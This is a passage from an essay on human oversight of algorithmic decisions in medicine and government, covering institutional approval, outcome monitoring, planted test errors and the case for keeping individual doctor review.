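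He would replace them with institutional oversight in two stages. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the agency's justification, and would have to approve it democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

In the first stage, a hospital might run a trial like the *JAMA* study with its own doctors before buying a diagnostic model. The trial would also need to measure errors separately for each patient group. The institution that wants to use the system would bear the burden, rather than patients who suspect they were harmed.

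But trial results may not hold in ordinary work. The hiring experiments in Europe and the United States produced almost opposite results, so a vendor could choose the setup that made its product look safest. The evidence also becomes outdated when the vendor updates the model. A long approval process could deprive patients of a system that would have helped them despite its flaws, as the aid in Skitka's experiment did overall. A public vote on a radiology model might attract few people who know what to ask.

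Institutional oversight can also be nominal if the overseers have no power to intervene. The EDPS paper describes how England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered most. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the algorithm was used.

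The 2026 *Lancet* Viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues offers a medical alternative with three parts: shared reasoning, community governance and institutional liability. For shared reasoning, doctors could record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, then work through any disagreement. In the skin disease experiment, committing to an answer first probably limited deference, but the gap between light and dark skin still grew for primary-care physicians.

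Community governance could bring in people who know where care already fails. Patients who speak through an interpreter, for example, might ask for error rates for their group, which a hospital had not thought to calculate. They would need access to those figures and some power to act on them.

Institutional liability has perhaps the clearest rationale. A hospital chooses the model, sets the workload and can compare results across thousands of patients, while a doctor usually can't. Having to pay for discriminatory errors would give the hospital a reason to look for them, but it might also discourage audits, because evidence of a disparity could be used in court. A liability rule would therefore work better if hospitals also had a duty to test for disparities.

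### Outcome monitoring and planted errors

Institutions could monitor outcomes by group whether or not they adopt these larger reforms. One doctor might need years to notice a disparity that a hospital can detect in weeks by pooling its doctors' records. Europe's new permission to process sensitive data makes such audits legally easier. The logs that Article 26 will require should also help, but the requirement covers only what the system records automatically, which may not include the doctor's initial and final decisions.

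Monitoring has two main limitations. It finds a problem only after some patients have been harmed, and it overlooks illnesses that nobody ever diagnosed.

Planted test errors avoid the second problem, because the hospital knows the right answer in advance. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital could slip old cases with confirmed diagnoses into its doctors' work and attach wrong advice to some of them, which is much safer than giving false advice about a current patient. It could also attach correct advice to others to measure how often doctors wrongly override it.

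A hospital can also use the test to look for discrimination by planting the same kind of error for different groups. Suppose doctors catch 60% of the model's errors for white patients and 40% for Black patients. The hospital would need about 94 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the sample-size formula used earlier for audits. Split among 50 doctors, the errors for both groups come to fewer than four per doctor.

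The tests can also serve as training. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who experienced a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. But planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the hospital will overestimate its doctors, and if they are much more common than real errors, doctors may become suspicious of good advice. The tests also measure only whether doctors catch the errors that somebody thought to plant.

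### The case for keeping individual review

None of these measures can do everything a reviewer does. An audit might show that a model usually predicts nursing-home stays well, but it can't show that a particular patient still needs intravenous antibiotics. Sterz and colleagues note the hope that people are better than machines at judging unusual cases and considering ethics and social norms. Allegheny's workers caught many scores that were wrongly low, which gives this hope some support.

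A reviewer can also correct an individual decision before it takes effect, while an audit in June can't help someone whom a hospital sent home with a heart attack in January. This timing matters most when the harm is serious and irreversible. It matters less for a rejected vitamin D claim that the insurer can pay later, provided that patients can easily appeal.

The argument from accountability is that someone should be able to explain a decision to the person it affects and answer for it. Patients can ask a doctor why they were refused a treatment, and can mention a fact that the doctor overlooked. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. It would therefore be unfair to blame a reviewer who lacks any of the three. The EDPS similarly warns organizations against using a human reviewer to deflect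 accountability for a system's decisions. It is fair to hold a doctor accountable for ignoring an obvious sign in one patient, but not for a disparity that only the hospital could have measured.

Reviewers can also inform the institution. If several nurses independently override a triage model for older women with chest pain, the hospital may learn from their reasons where to audit first. If it removed the nurses from the review process, it would lose that warning and, over time, the human judgments it could compare with the model's.

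These arguments support individual review only where reviewers have enough time, information and authority, and where they correct more errors than they add. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with such review. A hospital could keep its reviewers and still have to show, for each group of patients, that their review does more good than harm.
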